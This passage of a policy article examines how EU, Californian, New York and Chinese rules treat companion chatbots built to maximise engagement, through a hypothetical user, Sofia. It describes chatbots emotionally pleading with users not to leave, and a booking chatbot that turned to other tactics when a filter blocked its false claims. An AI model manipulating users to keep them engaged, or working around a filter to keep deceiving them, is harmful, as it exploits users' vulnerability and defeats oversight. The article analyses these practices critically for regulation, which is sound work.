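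The paper says that, on one reading, the ban would have covered Eliza. But the paper considers "purposefully" an exceptionally high bar, and thinks it would be difficult to attribute the death to the chatbot alone because the man was already ill. It adds that the company's interest in his attention "would not be served by the user's death".

If courts follow the Commission's guidelines, that would ease the first two problems. The guidelines don't require a human purpose. They require a plausible causal link between the technique and the harm, but the chatbot needn't be the only cause. The point about the company's interest is harder to answer, and it applies to any attempt to control engagement by banning serious harm. A company usually loses a customer who comes to serious harm, so it already has some reason to prevent that. But it profits from Sofia's extra twenty minutes, which do her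 very little harm on any one night.

### Twenty minutes of lost sleep

The European Commission lists several factors for deciding whether harm is significant, including how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible and how vulnerable the person is. Short-term, reversible effects count for less "unless they occur frequently". Sofia loses only a little sleep, but she loses it every night, and harms may accumulate. If she became depressed or could no longer sleep without the app, her case would be much stronger.

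The app's similar effect on many other people would help her less. If a million users each stayed an extra 80 seconds a night, about the largest gain in the farewell experiment, together they would lose some 22,000 hours a night. The Commission says that the number of people affected is relevant, but also that the effect on each individual must be "material and significant". None of these users suffers significant harm by losing 80 seconds.

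The guidelines include two examples of companion apps. To illustrate the psychological harm that the ban covers, the Commission describes an app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it and encourages addiction-like behaviour, which may lead to suicidal behaviour. The ban doesn't apply to the other example, a companion with humanlike features that "effectively makes users more engaged" but isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. Sofia's app is somewhere between the two, and the guidelines don't specify how attached she must become before her attachment is unhealthy.

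The threshold is deliberately high. The Commission reasons that authorities should interpret these bans narrowly because violations interfere the most with other people's freedom and carry the Act's largest fines. Ordinary overuse is therefore mostly a matter for other laws. EU consumer law already prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices without requiring significant harm, and the Commission now wants to rewrite it.

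### A switch for addictive features

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would prohibit companies from designing or running online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The existing Digital Services Act uses similar words but applies only to online platforms, whereas Article 10 would apply to any trader with an online interface. The Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover for widespread infringements.

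Sofia could use this article more easily than the AI Act because the article doesn't mention significant harm. She would still have to show that a sentence in a chat is part of how the company designs or operates its interface. The sentence probably is if the company trained the chatbot to write it, but lawmakers wrote such rules mainly with buttons and menus in mind.

The proposal also deals with engagement directly, which Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act* describes as a first for EU consumer law. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that users could switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling. News reports differ on what else they could switch off. Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media* describes features that encourage excessive or compulsive use, while Cyprus Mail's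 *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026) describes features that encourage excessive or compulsive spending. The difference matters to Sofia because she pays a flat monthly fee and spends no more when she stays up late.

The switch would let Sofia decide in the afternoon what she wants the app to do at eleven at night. That decision would be closer to her considered preference than anything she does mid-conversation, but she would have to know that the switch existed and suspect that she needed it. Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, objects that an "off" switch in the settings leaves all the responsibility with the user. The Brussels Times reports that her political group wants addictive features to stay off until a user explicitly turns them on. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, also complains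 that the proposal leaves too much to users. She adds that the Commission expects its measures could save consumers €13.7 billion a year, a figure that includes the value of lost time. That would cover time like Sofia's twenty minutes.

None of this is law yet. Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text, which would apply a year after entering into force. Meanwhile, Fakti.bg reports that in July 2026 the Commission provisionally found, under the Digital Services Act, that infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram may break that law, though the finding concerns feeds and not chatbots.

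### California, New York and China

California and New York have passed laws on companion chatbots. California's law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might think it was. They must always disclose this to users they know are minors, and remind those users to take a break at least every three hours. Operators also need a procedure for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide and self-harm, and for referring users at risk to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater.

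An earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals and from encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed this provision before they passed the bill, so the law doesn't restrict designing companion chatbots for engagement.

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to tell users of any age that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation (though no more than once a day) and then every three hours. Operators must also try to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. The law's definition of a companion includes remembering people's preferences to keep them engaged and asking them unprompted questions about their feelings, but the law doesn't restrict either practice. The state's attorney general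 can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

China's rules on human-like interaction services have been in force since 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 dealt with dependence much more directly. It prohibited providers from designing services with the goal of replacing people's social lives, controlling their minds or inducing dependence. It also required them to tell people they were talking to AI, watch for signs of dependence, and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. Companion services had to offer an easy way to exit and stop promptly when a user asked to leave. The draft shows what worried the regulator, but companies' current duties may differ.

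| Rule | Telling people it is a machine | Breaks | Dependence | Design for engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles of Robotics, not law | Yes | No | Only if someone exploits a vulnerable user | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Required elsewhere in the Act | No | If significant harm is likely | Only if all the conditions hold, including harm |
| EU Digital Fairness Act, proposal | Not its main concern | No | Not directly | Users could switch some features off |
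| California, SB 243 | If people might be misled, and always for known minors | Every three hours, for known minors | No | Removed from the bill |
| New York | At the start and every three hours | No | No | No |
| China, draft of December 2025 | Yes | After two hours | Yes | Providers may not aim at dependence |

If Sofia lived in New York, she would get a daily notice that her companion isn't human, which she already knows. In California, she might not get the notice at all, because she is an adult and nobody has misled her. Neither law would stop the app from pleading with her to stay at eleven, but the Chinese draft would have required it to let her leave.

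The three-hour reminders wouldn't help her either, because she never talks for that long. They were designed for very long sessions, which may well be the most dangerous for a child in distress, and not to make it easier to say goodbye.

### Objections to regulating engagement

New York relies heavily on disclosure, which may not work. *Manipulation and the AI Act* argues that people can form an emotional bond with a chatbot they know to be artificial and cites evidence that labels may even deepen their trust. The Dutch children who learned that Nao had no feelings still felt close to it.

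However, these labels disclose what the machine is but not what it is for. Sofia might react differently to a notice saying "This app earns more when you stay, and people who read this message usually do". Harvard VPAL's report that curiosity holds people less when they perceive a manipulative intention gives some reason to think so. Principles of Robotics had already made a similar suggestion, that owners should perhaps be able to learn what a robot's makers built it to do. Nobody seems to have tested a notice like this on people who have used a companion for months, and Sofia might stop reading it after a week.

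A second objection is that legislators can't restrict engagement without also restricting quality, since people also stay with a good physics teacher. This is a fair criticism of at least the last part of the provision that California removed. A language app with better lessons encourages people to use it more, so a company could hardly know how to comply. The European Commission avoids the problem by excluding the legitimate pursuit of engagement from its ban, but it then has to rely on significant harm to distinguish banned practices from permitted ones.

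A law could instead name particular acts. Recognizing that a chatbot has answered "goodnight" by begging the user to stay requires no theory of quality, and the farewell study's two coders nearly always agreed on which replies did this. The list would need regular updates because companies would look for tactics it didn't name, much as the booking chatbot switched to other tactics when a filter blocked its false claims. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would let the Commission add to its list of banned designs without a new law. Another suggestion is to have independent testers rate companion apps, as Euro NCAP rates the safety of new cars. This would also give authorities evidence they now struggle to collect.

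Some adults want a companion like the possessive vampire who blocks the door, and it is hard to see why a government should forbid him. A rule about pleading could allow him by requiring the app to let people go unless they have asked for something else, which is the approach Van Brempt's group wants for addictive features generally. Someone who enjoys the vampire would have to change a setting once, whereas Sofia now has to resist a plea every night. Supporters of the opt-out could reply that most people never change a default, so this rule would in practice decide for them. But either default would do that, and there seems to be more reason to favour the one that lets people leave.

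In the United States, the most serious objection to such laws is based on the First Amendment, which limits what governments can forbid people to say. A ban on robots saying "I need you" would restrict words, but courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's words count as protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech.

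Even if a chatbot's output is speech, American courts don't protect commercial speech that misleads people. A false plea that keeps a paying customer in an app might count as misleading, though the company would no doubt argue that it was fiction she had chosen to take part in. Legislators could avoid much of this argument by regulating how chatbots are trained rather than what they say. They could, for example, prohibit companies from rewarding a chatbot for anything a user does after saying goodbye. The app could still tell Sofia that it needed her, but its maker couldn't reward it in training for getting her to stay.
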